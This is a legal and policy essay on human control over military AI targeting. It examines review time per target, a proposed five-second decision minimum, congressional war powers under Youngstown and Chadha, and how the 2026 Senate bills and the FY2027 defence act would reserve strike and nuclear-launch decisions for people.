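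The public does not know how often Maven was wrong in Iran. The early tests on tanks predate the war by years, and engineers have since changed the system. Accuracy can also depend heavily on location. Maven's image recognition initially relied on data from the Middle East, mainly Afghanistan, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group. When the military wanted to follow refugees in Ukraine in 2022, the system was of little use until engineers added satellite images from there. Congress should therefore ask for accuracy figures for each theatre of war, since one overall figure could hide such a failure.

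Early in the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. In November 2026, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

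So the public does not know whether software proposed the school as a target, passed on an old entry, or had nothing to do with it. The public also does not know how long anyone spent checking the target. Minab is not yet proof that AI caused a massacre. But if the reports about warnings are right, people had the information they needed to stop the strike and failed to do so. A rule requiring only that a person approve each target would not have helped. A more useful rule would have required a fresh check of old intelligence and a named officer's written reason for overriding any warning.

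Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### How much time was there for each target?

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Multiply the number of reviewers by the minutes each one worked, then divide by the number of targets. For the number of reviewers, one can borrow from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven before the war. It needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000, as Kahn and colleagues note. If 20 people worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, then:

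20 reviewers × 720 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 14.4 minutes per target

The table applies the same assumption of 20 people working 12 hours a day to all three figures.

| Reported pace | Basis | Targets per hour | Reviewer minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | Press reports | 42 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Sworn declaration | 21 | 28.8 |
| 17,000 in 40 days | Attributed to Airwars, unconfirmed | 18 | 33.9 |

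These numbers do not measure how carefully anyone reviewed the targets in Iran. The number of reviewers is not public. If there were 200, each would have had 144 minutes per target on the first day. If there were 20 and two had to check each target separately, each would have had only 7.2 minutes per target. Reviewers could also have decided on some targets much faster than the average.

The largest problem is that many of the targets were developed earlier. Militaries keep files on air bases, missile sites and headquarters for years before a war, so a quick final check may follow weeks of careful analysis. But that analysis protects civilians only if it is still correct, and a military building may since have become a school. A minimum review time would therefore be a poor safeguard on its own. The law should also require the file to show when someone last confirmed what the site is and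 who uses it.

### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule for operational need if they notified Congress. Defences against incoming rockets and missiles would be exempt.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* places its five-second figure between two limits drawn from earlier research. The lower limit comes from studies of drivers taking back control from self-driving cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a basic picture of the traffic, and drivers with more time understood it better, up to about seven seconds. The upper limit comes from research on telling friendly from enemy forces, in which soldiers did worse when information about positions was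 about ten seconds late.

Neither study fits the purpose well. A driver has to see where the other cars are, while an operator may have to work out whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel. The group acknowledges that it used driving studies because there is little direct research. The research on late information is even less relevant because it concerns the age of the data, not how long people have to think. An operator who watches a live picture for 20 seconds faces a different problem from one who sees a position that is 20 seconds old.

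The group's own examples show the limits of a time rule. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The operator who fired on one of them, a British Tornado jet, had less than ten seconds to decide, which may already have been more than the proposed minimum. In the other accident, an officer apparently misunderstood the controls, which more time would not have corrected. The Army had put launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing, but the officer ordered them made ready, apparently without realising or remembering that the system would then fire automatically.

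A five-second minimum would barely constrain the use of decision-support software, because a single officer could approve 1,000 targets at that rate in 83 minutes. The proposal makes more sense for its intended use, as a minimum for weapons that would otherwise fire at people or vehicles with no pause. Even there, Congress should call it a minimum delay and not suggest that five seconds is adequate review. Otherwise the Pentagon could cite compliance as proof of human judgment. Tests with trained operators and realistic targets would provide a better basis for the number. Congress could require those tests by statute and require the Pentagon to revise the minimum afterwards.

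### When people make the decision worse

The strongest reason for caution about all such rules is that people make mistakes too. In Maven's early tests, human analysts beat the software by a wide margin but still misidentified 16% of the tanks. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues point out that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

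Mandatory human review can therefore overturn correct answers as well as wrong ones. The judges in Green's review often overturned correct answers when they detained people the software had recommended releasing. Review also takes time, and it becomes impossible when an enemy jams the link between a weapon and its operator. Someone who accepts all this could still prefer human review because only a person can be held responsible for a death, but that reason does not show that human review saves lives.

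Agencies could give the same cases to people alone, to software alone and to the two together, then compare their errors. Which arrangement makes the fewest will probably vary by task. Congress could require this comparison before it sets the human role for a given use, and again after major changes to the software. If people and software together made more errors than the software alone, the agency would have to redesign the human review or explain why it was keeping the current one.

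A statute can also treat the two kinds of error differently. It could require human approval for an attack while allowing either a person or a machine to stop one. If software detected signs of a school or an airliner, it would block the strike until an officer recorded a reason to proceed. Forces would miss some military targets and, in the worst case, be delayed while a real attacker approached. The rule also might not work, since the crew of the *Vincennes* believed they were under attack and might have overridden the block.

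## The constitutional power to require a human decision

Congress can require that a person make the decision on a strike or a nuclear launch only if the Constitution gives it that power. The Constitution splits authority over war between Congress and the president, and the Supreme Court has seldom had to decide where one branch's authority ends. The Court has settled a few points, but on most others there are only the arguments of scholars and executive branch lawyers.

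### What each branch can claim

Congress can declare war, raise and fund armed forces, and make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". It can also pass laws necessary and proper for carrying out federal powers, including the president's. No agency may spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

The power to declare war is the least useful of these for regulating AI. Super (2026) wrote in *A Different Approach to War Powers Regulation* that President Trump's attacks on Venezuela and Iran "certainly sound the death knell" for it. Even if it were fully effective, it would govern whether the country fights and have little bearing on who picks the targets. The power to make rules for the armed forces is more useful. Congress has used it to write the military's criminal code, which determines which orders soldiers must obey. That power does not cover the CIA,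 a civilian agency, so for intelligence work Congress would rely on its control of federal spending and its authority to organise the government.

The president is commander in chief, and Congress cannot give supreme command to anyone else. Presidents may also repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. When the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports in 1863, it described the president as "bound to resist force by force", a passage quoted in a recent Cipher Brief defence of presidential war powers. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* (Anderson, 2025) explains that executive branch lawyers go further and treat national self-defence as an exclusive presidential authority. If they are right, Congress could not limit that authority at all, but the Supreme Court has never held that.

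But *Little v. Barreme* (1804) supports Congress's power to limit military action. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to stop ships coming from those ports too. Captain George Little did so, and the Supreme Court held him personally liable for the damage because the president's orders did not excuse an officer who went beyond the limit Congress had set.

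### Jackson's three categories

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government argued that troops needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. The most influential opinion was Justice Jackson's concurrence, which set out a framework that makes the president's power depend on what Congress has done. Later majorities adopted that framework.

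| What Congress has done | The president's power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | At its greatest: the president's own power plus all that Congress can delegate | Congress approves a system that retaliates automatically if Washington is destroyed |
| Stayed silent | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | No statute mentions automatic retaliation, and the president orders it |
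| Forbidden the action | At its "lowest ebb": the president's own power minus any that Congress has over the matter | Congress bans automatic retaliation, and the president orders it anyway |

A president who breaks a statute that appears valid can therefore win in court only by showing that the decision belongs to the president alone. Whether Congress has authorised, prohibited or ignored an action may also determine how closely judges examine it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities*. The Supreme Court first accepted a president's open defiance of a foreign affairs statute in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a case about whether passports could list Israel as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem. The Court held that only the president can recognise foreign governments and their territory.

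The president has a stronger claim to power over military command than over passports, but Jackson accepted that Congress's rules for the armed forces may intrude on command to some "unknown" extent. Nobody has determined that extent since, so anyone defending a statute that requires human judgment would have to rely on its particular terms.

### A ban on AI deciding a nuclear launch

The June 2026 memorandum dropped the executive's own rule on using AI to make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, so a statute forbidding that use would move the president's power to allow it from Jackson's uncertain middle category to the weakest one.

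The executive's best argument is that the country's survival could depend on letting a machine decide to retaliate. An enemy might destroy Washington before anyone could respond, or attack too fast for a person to assess the warning. If a machine were the only way to retaliate in time, a ban on such decisions would stop the president from defending the country, and an enemy who foresaw this might be more likely to attack. On this view, a president with a duty to resist force by force must be free to choose the means.

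The ban leaves the president free to launch, or refuse to, at any moment, but not to give that choice to software. Congress also decides which weapons the country buys, and could decline to pay for an automatic launch system. The danger of a destroyed capital is real, but President Eisenhower dealt with it by authorising seven military officials to launch, and Congress could similarly allow human successors to decide.

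The ban on machine decisions is easier to defend than the nuclear bills of 2017, which would have required Congress to declare war before a president ordered the first use of nuclear weapons. Those bills, discussed in DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*, would have stopped a president from acting on the president's own judgment, while the ban ensures that some person's judgment is involved. No court has ruled on either kind of limit, but the ban would probably survive unless judges accepted the executive's broadest claim about self-defence.

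### A named officer for every strike

A statute requiring a named officer to approve each strike is much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Four justices wrote in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that Congress may pass laws essential to fighting a war, except those that interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Their concurrence does not bind later courts, but executive lawyers still rely on the distinction. Choosing which subordinate directs an attack looks like command. The statute would also let the officer veto a strike ordered by the president, the commander in chief.

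Requiring a human decision could also change how a campaign is fought. If one officer had to approve every target, then at the reported pace of the first day in Iran, that officer would have had about 86 seconds for each, working without sleep. An enemy could stop all American strikes by killing that officer or cutting communications.

Defenders of the statute can cite Captain Little's case. Congress has long regulated how American forces fight, including by banning torture, and presidents have no general right to ignore such rules when they are inconvenient in battle. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush's military commissions at Guantánamo Bay violated the military code that Congress had written. But that case was about trying prisoners, and approving an air strike is closer to the conduct of a campaign.

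The outcome of a court challenge could therefore depend on how Congress drafts the law. The law would be more likely to survive if it required approval by any qualified officer in the chain of command, let the president approve a strike in that officer's place, and exempted immediate self-defence. It would then ensure that someone exercises judgment without Congress choosing that person or the target. A court might still find that the law intruded too far on the president's power to command the forces, since the boundary between that power and Congress's power to regulate them is unclear.

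### A duty to tell Congress

A duty to notify Congress leaves the decision with the president. The executive would object mainly to the loss of secrecy, because a notice could expose an operation, an intelligence source or a weakness in the software, and presidents claim constitutional authority to control such information. In *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, Ashley Deeks treats it as a difficult question how far Congress may require reports on classified delegations of presidential power.

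Congress has a strong argument for requiring reports, because it cannot fund the armed forces or write rules for them without knowing what they do. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court recognised that the power to obtain information is an essential part of the power to legislate. For decades, presidents have also accepted statutes requiring reports on covert action, while reserving their constitutional objections. The safest version would let the president act first and report promptly to a few cleared members, and it would probably be the easiest of the three sample statutes to defend. A rule requiring notice before every urgent operation would start to resemble a limit on self-defence.

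### Does the Constitution already require a person to decide?

If the Constitution itself required a human decision, Congress would not need a statute. It does assume that officials are human, since it requires a president to be at least 35 years old and executive officers to swear an oath. But that does not mean a president must personally make every decision, and no court has ruled on whether a president may leave a decision to a machine.

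Deeks approaches the question as one of delegation, the handing of official power to someone else. Presidents have delegated the authority to use force before. Eisenhower did so in his nuclear orders, and more recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without presidential approval. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Deeks suggests that using a system that responds to an attack by itself may amount to another such delegation, this time to a machine. One example would be a cyber system that sets off software hidden in an attacker's network and causes physical damage.

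Deeks worries that delegation weakens civilian control, that the delegate may not do what the president intended, and that delegation makes it hard to tell who decided. All three problems are worse with a machine. Unlike a machine, a general who misunderstands an order can explain the mistake afterwards and face a court martial.

The law on delegation gives Deeks some support. A federal statute lets presidents delegate functions that the law gives them, but only to agency heads and other Senate-confirmed officials, which excludes software. It also requires the president to publish the delegation and remain responsible for the delegated functions. But the statute does not limit any inherent power the president may have to delegate, and the executive can argue that this power covers military command.

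In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may generally delegate to its own subordinates unless Congress indicates otherwise, but needs clear authority to delegate to outsiders. Software fits neither category well. The government will call it a tool, like a landmine or a heat-seeking missile, and say that the commander who switched it on made the decision. That argument is persuasive when the commander could predict what the system would do, but less so when the system interprets an ambiguous event and starts a fight that nobody ordered.

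*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks 2018) opens with a scenario in which Estonian and Russian patrols, each with an armed robot, meet at the border. An Estonian soldier trips and fires by accident, and the Russian robot records the shots. If a robot in that position fired back, it would be odd to say that the officer who sent it on a routine patrol had chosen to begin hostilities.

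For American forces, such an exchange would also raise the question of who authorised the war. *Delegating War Powers* (2024) points out that every major US war in the last sixty years has rested on an authorisation from Congress. The authorisation passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 covers those whom the president "determines" were responsible. One could read that word as requiring a human determination, though the law was written with no thought of machines. It does not clearly require the president's own judgment, since subordinates have applied it to particular groups and people for years. The executive holds that hostilities count as "war" in the constitutional sense only if their expected nature, scope and duration are serious enough. On that view, a brief exchange between robots would not need Congress's approval, even if it led to something larger.

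The Supreme Court once enforced a requirement of personal judgment against the military. An army court had sentenced Major Benjamin Runkle to dismissal, which by statute took effect only if the president approved it. The order came from the secretary of war and did not show that President Grant had decided the matter himself. In *Runkle v. United States* (1887), the Court held that the law required the president's personal judgment and that Grant could not delegate it. Later decisions read the case narrowly, and it concerned something close to a judicial ruling, but it is still a helpful precedent for Congress because the requirement came from a statute.

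### The Appointments Clause argument

Another constitutional argument starts from the Appointments Clause. The president appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint lesser ones. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), anyone who holds a continuing office and exercises "significant authority" under federal law has needed one of these appointments. The argument extends this settled rule to software. On this view, if software exercises such authority, the government has given an officer's power to something that nobody appointed and that cannot take an oath.

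In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that it was unconstitutional for patent judges whom the Senate had not confirmed to issue final decisions that no superior in the executive branch could review. The Court gave the head of the patent office the power to review those decisions. By analogy, software should not be able to put someone on a watch list permanently if no properly appointed official can overturn the result.

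The argument works badly for weapons. Enlisted soldiers are not officers in the constitutional sense, yet they fire at people in every war. Killing is therefore not by itself the kind of authority the Appointments Clause reserves for officers, though setting the rules on whom to attack may be. The remedy would also be modest. In *Arthrex* the Court required only that a superior be able to review decisions. An agency could satisfy that by giving an official the power to overrule the software, even if that official never reviewed its decisions.

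In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI uses the comparison with officers differently. O'Keefe argues that Congress should approve some AI systems, much as the Senate confirms the head of a department, because one system might eventually do a whole department's work. O'Keefe proposes this as policy and does not claim that the Constitution requires it.

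The case for an existing constitutional duty is therefore weak in practice. Deeks urges Congress to legislate. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a collection of advice for the Australian government, Deeks also asks for clear guidance on whether domestic law allows leaders to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and under what standards.

### Why a committee cannot veto a weapon

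Congress often wants to permit something in general but stop particular uses of it. For much of the twentieth century it did this with the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers, or a committee, cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. The Supreme Court stripped these vetoes of legal force in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because of the hardship it would cause. The law allowed either chamber to reverse such a suspension, and in 1975 the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five others. The Senate and the president took no part. The Court struck down the House's power in four steps:

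1. The House's vote changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. Without it, Chadha could stay; with it, the government had to deport him.
2. An action with that effect is legislative, whatever Congress calls it.
3. Legislation must pass both chambers and go to the president, who can sign or veto it.
4. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in a few cases, such as impeachment and the confirmation of officials. Cancelling an executive decision is not among them.

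The ruling bears directly on the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June. The Senate committee's draft defence bill largely follows their text, according to the Arms Control Association. One clause in the Coons-Reed bill would lift the bill's main oversight and review requirements for certain weapons that no person continuously monitors. The defence secretary would first have to find the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, then notify the congressional defence committees. The exemption would apply only if "no congressional defense committee has objected" within 30 days.

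Any one of the four committees, two in each chamber, could block the exemption. Its objection would change the defence secretary's legal authority without a vote of either full chamber or any role for the president. That is a legislative veto, and it has a weaker constitutional basis than the one the House used against Chadha, because a committee does not speak for its whole chamber.

The objection clause is almost certainly unconstitutional as written. Coons and Reed could answer that a committee's objection changes nothing, because it would merely leave in place requirements that Congress as a whole had imposed. Justice Byron White made much the same argument in his *Chadha* dissent, reasoning that deportation was already the rule and the House had only declined to allow an exception. The majority rejected that argument, and the Court did not suggest that military legislation was different.

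Whether the exemption would survive without the veto is less certain, and matters more for human judgment. In *Chadha*, the Court removed the veto but left the executive's power to suspend deportations. If a court treated the Coons-Reed clause the same way, the defence secretary could exempt an unmonitored weapon merely by giving notice, and Congress would lose the control the clause was meant to give it. A court could instead strike out the whole exemption if it concluded that Congress would not have passed it without the veto. Congress could prevent the worse outcome by adding one sentence that makes the exemption invalid if the objection procedure is.

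Congress could lawfully redesign the clause in two ways. It could keep the notice and the 30-day wait, which the Court accepted in *Chadha*, but require a new law to block the weapon. The president could veto that law, however, and an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Alternatively, Congress could keep the requirements in force for the weapon until a new law exempted it, as O'Keefe's proposal does. Ordinary majorities could then exempt a weapon, and human monitoring would continue if Congress did nothing.

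If Congress tries to block a weapon and fails, the attempt might still influence courts. Eichensehr (2021) proposes that when both chambers pass a measure and the president vetoes it, courts should treat Congress's opposition as a reason to read the president's claimed authority narrowly. The proposal would help only where the president's authority was already unclear.

Committee objections also influence agencies, even without legal force. Congress has written hundreds of committee vetoes into statutes since 1983, and agencies have often complied because the same committees write their next budget. A defence secretary might therefore withdraw a weapon after an objection that no court would enforce. But a secretary determined to use it could go ahead, and the committees could not respond until the next budget.

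## Statutes that reserve decisions for people

The United States has a statute on AI and nuclear launch, but it only declares a policy. Section 1638 of the FY2025 defence act, which became law in December 2024, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

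The section uses the word "should" and does not order any official to act, so the Pentagon could build an automatic launch system without violating it. A court might still count the policy against a president who claimed that Congress had no view. The wording also assumes that a president made the decision and protects only the human steps that follow, such as a crew turning its keys.

To be binding, a statute has to order or forbid something. Several senators proposed such statutes in 2026, and the Senate committee included some of their language in its draft of the FY2027 defence bill.

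### Bans, authorisations and design duties

Suppose the Air Force has a drone that can patrol for ten hours, recognise the radar trucks that guide enemy missiles, and attack them. Congress could restrict it in three ways:

- A flat ban would forbid anyone to switch on the drone's autonomous attack mode.
- A required authorisation would let the drone find and follow a truck, but not fire until an officer approved the attack.
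- A design duty would make the manufacturer include a video link and a way to call off an attack. A commander could still let the drone choose trucks and attack them.

The ban is the easiest to check because it leaves nothing to an official's discretion. Like a rule requiring a human in the loop, it suits a nuclear launch better than ordinary targeting, where an agency could comply by having someone approve the software's list of targets.

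How much an authorisation protects depends on whether the person approves a single attack or a whole type of weapon. An under secretary who approves a drone for service cannot know what it will attack months later or whether civilians will be nearby. Approving the weapon is still useful, because a senior official with weeks to decide can demand evidence that an officer in battle could not collect, but it cannot replace judgment about the particular target.

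A design duty reaches the engineers, but it needs a matching duty on commanders to exercise the judgment it makes possible.

All three forms depend on much the same people for enforcement. Military personnel must obey lawful orders, but a statute can make an order unlawful, giving an officer legal grounds to refuse to switch on a forbidden system. Superiors can discipline anyone who violates the statute, and inspectors general can report violators.

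Congress can also write the rule as a limit on spending. In 2023 a bipartisan group that included Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed to deny funds for any autonomous weapon that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. If Congress put such a limit in an appropriations act, officials who spent money against it would generally also violate the Antideficiency Act. That law requires agencies to report violations to Congress and carries criminal penalties, though prosecutions are almost unheard of. A spending limit would do little about software that the Pentagon had already bought and could put to a forbidden use at no extra cost.

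### What the 2026 bills would reserve

Democrats wrote five of the six main Senate bills: Senator Mark Kelly's bill on ultimate human responsibility, the Coons-Reed bill, Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (the HALO Act; U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act. Kelly wrote the sixth, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act, with a Republican, Tom Cotton.

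| Sponsor | Main rule | What people must decide or be able to do | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Bans on named uses | Authorise lethal attacks | Covers only the uses it names |
| Schiff | Duties for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Check outputs against the law; activate, stop or disable the system | Concentrates on weapons |
| Coons and Reed | Testing and certification | Exercise more or less judgment, depending on the risk to life | Defence secretary could exempt some unmonitored weapons |
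| Gillibrand | Senior approval of "high-consequence" uses | Approve the use in writing before deployment | Safeguards apply "as appropriate to the application" |
| Kelly | Design duty | Supervise, intervene in and stop the use of force | Many duties apply only as far as "practicable" |
| Kelly and Cotton | Study of AI's effects on personnel | Nothing; it reserves no decision | Not applicable |

Slotkin's bill relies most on bans. It targets autonomous killing without human authorisation, the launch of nuclear weapons by AI, and AI surveillance of Americans. According to Just Security, it would also require proof that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained human operators. Maven's early software, which recognised fewer tanks than human analysts did, would have failed that test. But Slotkin's is the only one of the six bills that does not try to ensure that users understand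 the system. An officer could therefore give the required authorisation for an attack without knowing when the software tends to fail.

Schiff's bill would require more of the operator, who would have to assess whether the system's outputs comply with US and international law. Just Security found no other bill that requires operators to make a legal judgment; the rest concentrate on technical skill. The duty would help in the case of the officer who has an hour to review 50 targets. To approve a site, the officer would have to judge whether it was a lawful target, and could not honestly claim to have done so after only glancing at an image. But the bill sets no minimum time or information for the assessment, so it could become another formality.

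The bill also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon's directive exempts from senior review because a person selects the target.

Gillibrand's bill has the widest reach. It lists uses that the defence secretary must designate as high-consequence, including "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations", which would cover the decision-support software that the directive leaves out. The list also includes autonomous weapons, cyber operations with effects outside the department's own systems, and some analysis of people inside the United States. Before any such application could go into operation, an official at or above the rank of under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to determine in writing that it met the bill's safeguards.

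This is approval of a type of use, so one signature could cover years of Maven's target recommendations and thousands of strikes. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring staff to send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. The requirement sensibly directs human attention to the cases that need it most, but it depends on the software detecting when its outputs are uncertain. It would miss a target that the system misidentified with confidence.

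The Coons-Reed bill would have the Pentagon sort AI capabilities by how much human judgment each one needs to reduce risks to life. Varying the level makes sense because the department uses AI for tasks as different as payroll and bombing. But because the Pentagon would assign the levels, they would constrain it only if Congress set some of them itself.

Kelly's bill comes closest to a pure design duty. The only approval it would require is for weapons that can select and engage targets "without human supervision", which the Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify before the armed forces could field them. A manufacturer might therefore avoid certification by adding a screen and a supervisor, even if the supervisor could not react in time to stop an attack. Congress could close this gap by requiring certification for every autonomous weapon and making the director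 test whether a supervisor can stop an attack in time.

The WARP Act would order a study of where AI improves or degrades the performance of military personnel. It would not directly protect any decision, but the study could reveal where the people in charge are no longer capable of the judgment that the other five bills all rely on.

### From the bills to the defence act

Few stand-alone bills on military policy become law, so their sponsors usually try to attach them to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

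The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). A subcommittee draft published by the committee had included an update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems as section 1513, which apparently became section 1524 of the committee's bill. If an order to update a policy leaves the content to the department, it is much weaker than a statute that reserves a decision for people.

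The Senate committee went further in its version, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which it approved 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Section 1647 covers policy for autonomous weapons and AI acquisition, and section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force. Section 1649 orders an assessment of how AI affects the skills of military personnel, which was the subject of the WARP Act. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) reports that Kelly secured a provision meant to keep people in authority over lethal force.

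The committee's Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed language into the base text, according to the Arms Control Association. A rule that only Democrats supported would have had little chance in a Republican Congress. The draft would also put the review process in the Pentagon's directive into law, so the department could not drop it when it rewrites the directive.

The Senate draft contains one flat ban, on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would turn the 2024 policy into a prohibition, covering both the president's decision and the steps that carry it out. The ban is narrower than the executive branch's rescinded 2024 rule, which also covered actions critical to the president's decision and the decision to stop using nuclear weapons. It would not cover an AI system that advised against a ceasefire or controlled whether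 a recall order went out.

The Senate did not take up the bill in July. A vote to bring it to the floor failed on 14 July, and its supporters made the motion again on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, still called for robust limits on military AI in the final act.

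The compromise text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December 2026, when it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. It combines defence policy with the annual intelligence bill and unrelated measures on water projects and forests. It is unclear whether the text keeps the Senate's nuclear ban and the Senate's clauses on human oversight, or which section numbers they would have.

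If the negotiators dropped the ban, the non-binding policy of 2024 would remain the only statute on AI and nuclear launch. They may also have moved some of the Senate's requests into the joint explanatory statement, which accompanies the act and explains what they did. Negotiators often use such statements to request a Pentagon briefing in place of a clause they dropped. The department usually complies, but a request for a briefing does not require that a person make any particular decision.

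### Decisions that software makes earlier

A person can make the final decision and still have little influence on the outcome. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were incoming. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a false alarm and reported it as one. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the error. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, so a ban on machines deciding to launch would have allowed the Soviet Union to replace him with software. If the software had accepted the warning, Soviet leaders would have had a few minutes to decide how to respond to a false alarm.

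The Senate committee's nuclear ban has the same gap. Software could classify a radar track as a missile, estimate how long the president had to respond and recommend a reply, as long as the president gave the order. Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, an earlier step, but the committee left that out, as the Arms Control Association notes. Her bill also includes AI that selects nuclear targets in its list of applications that a senior official can approve. Congress would have to state that the ban takes priority, or an under secretary might claim the power to approve such AI.

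A better nuclear clause would require people to decide both whether an attack is under way and whether to launch. The United States already seeks confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar. Congress could require a trained officer to assess the raw data from both before anyone tells the president that missiles are coming. Software could still raise the alarm. The officer's review would add a minute or two, which could be a serious drawback if the missiles were fired from a submarine near the coast.

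Conventional targeting has too many early steps to reserve them all for people. An officer cannot watch every hour of footage that the software discards, for example. Congress would do better to reserve the steps where an error is both likely and hard to correct later, such as removing a building from the list of protected sites or classifying a person as a fighter. Everyone who handles the person's file after that classification tends to treat it as fact.

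### Waivers and undefined terms

Nearly every rule of this kind allows exceptions, though not always through a formal waiver. Kelly's bill has no waiver clause, but its qualifying phrases could excuse the Pentagon from much of what it requires. A formal waiver would be stricter in some respects, because someone has to sign it and investigators can later find out who did and when. If an engineer concludes that a shutdown switch is not "practicable", there may be no record of that decision outside the company.

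The bill also exempts weapons that intercept incoming threats, provided they are designed to operate under human supervision. This is a sound way to handle emergencies that Congress can foresee, because the exemption covers a known task and no official has to declare an emergency to use it.

Congress could allow a waiver for unforeseen emergencies. The defence secretary or the deputy would have to sign it personally and give written reasons, and it would cover only one named system and one operation. It would lapse after perhaps 30 days unless the same official renewed it. The 2024 Framework's waivers lasted a year, which was long enough for an exception to become normal practice. The nuclear ban should have no waiver, because any official who had time to sign one could make the decision instead.

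The approval clause in Gillibrand's bill has no exception for urgent operations. But the safeguards that the official must confirm, including testing and procedures for overriding the system, apply only "as appropriate to the application". That phrase can create an exception, because the official who wants to deploy the software may also be the one who decides that a realistic test is not appropriate. Congress could list the safeguards that apply in every case, starting with operational testing for any software that recommends targets.

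Kelly's bill also never defines artificial intelligence, so the Pentagon could argue that a program following fixed rules is not AI. Gillibrand's bill borrows a definition from a 2020 statute that covers machine-based systems making predictions, recommendations or decisions, which is broad enough for most targeting software. A missing definition matters most for nuclear weapons. A simple switch that launched missiles whenever Washington stopped transmitting would need no machine learning, and it would be at least as dangerous as a system that used it. The Senate committee was therefore right to cover autonomy as well as AI.

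Any definition of "decision" in a bill will leave room for legal argument. For example, a president who orders missiles to launch automatically once three sensors agree has made a decision, and the government could argue that the machine merely carried it out. Congress could block this argument by requiring a person to decide after the event that prompts the launch, so that a standing order would not count.

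### The CIA and policy advice

The six bills are about the armed forces and place duties on the defence secretary, who also oversees the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies, but not the CIA. If the CIA carried out the drone strike on the suspected militant leader in the earlier example, a rule on the Pentagon's use of force would not apply. The rule would have a perverse result if an administration moved operations to the CIA to avoid it.

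Congress could avoid this by applying the duty to any federal agency that uses lethal force, wherever its staff work. The compromise bill is a convenient place for such a clause because one of its nine divisions is the annual intelligence act. The clause would also have to cover joint operations, in which one agency supplies the target and another flies the drone. Otherwise each agency could claim that the other made the decision.

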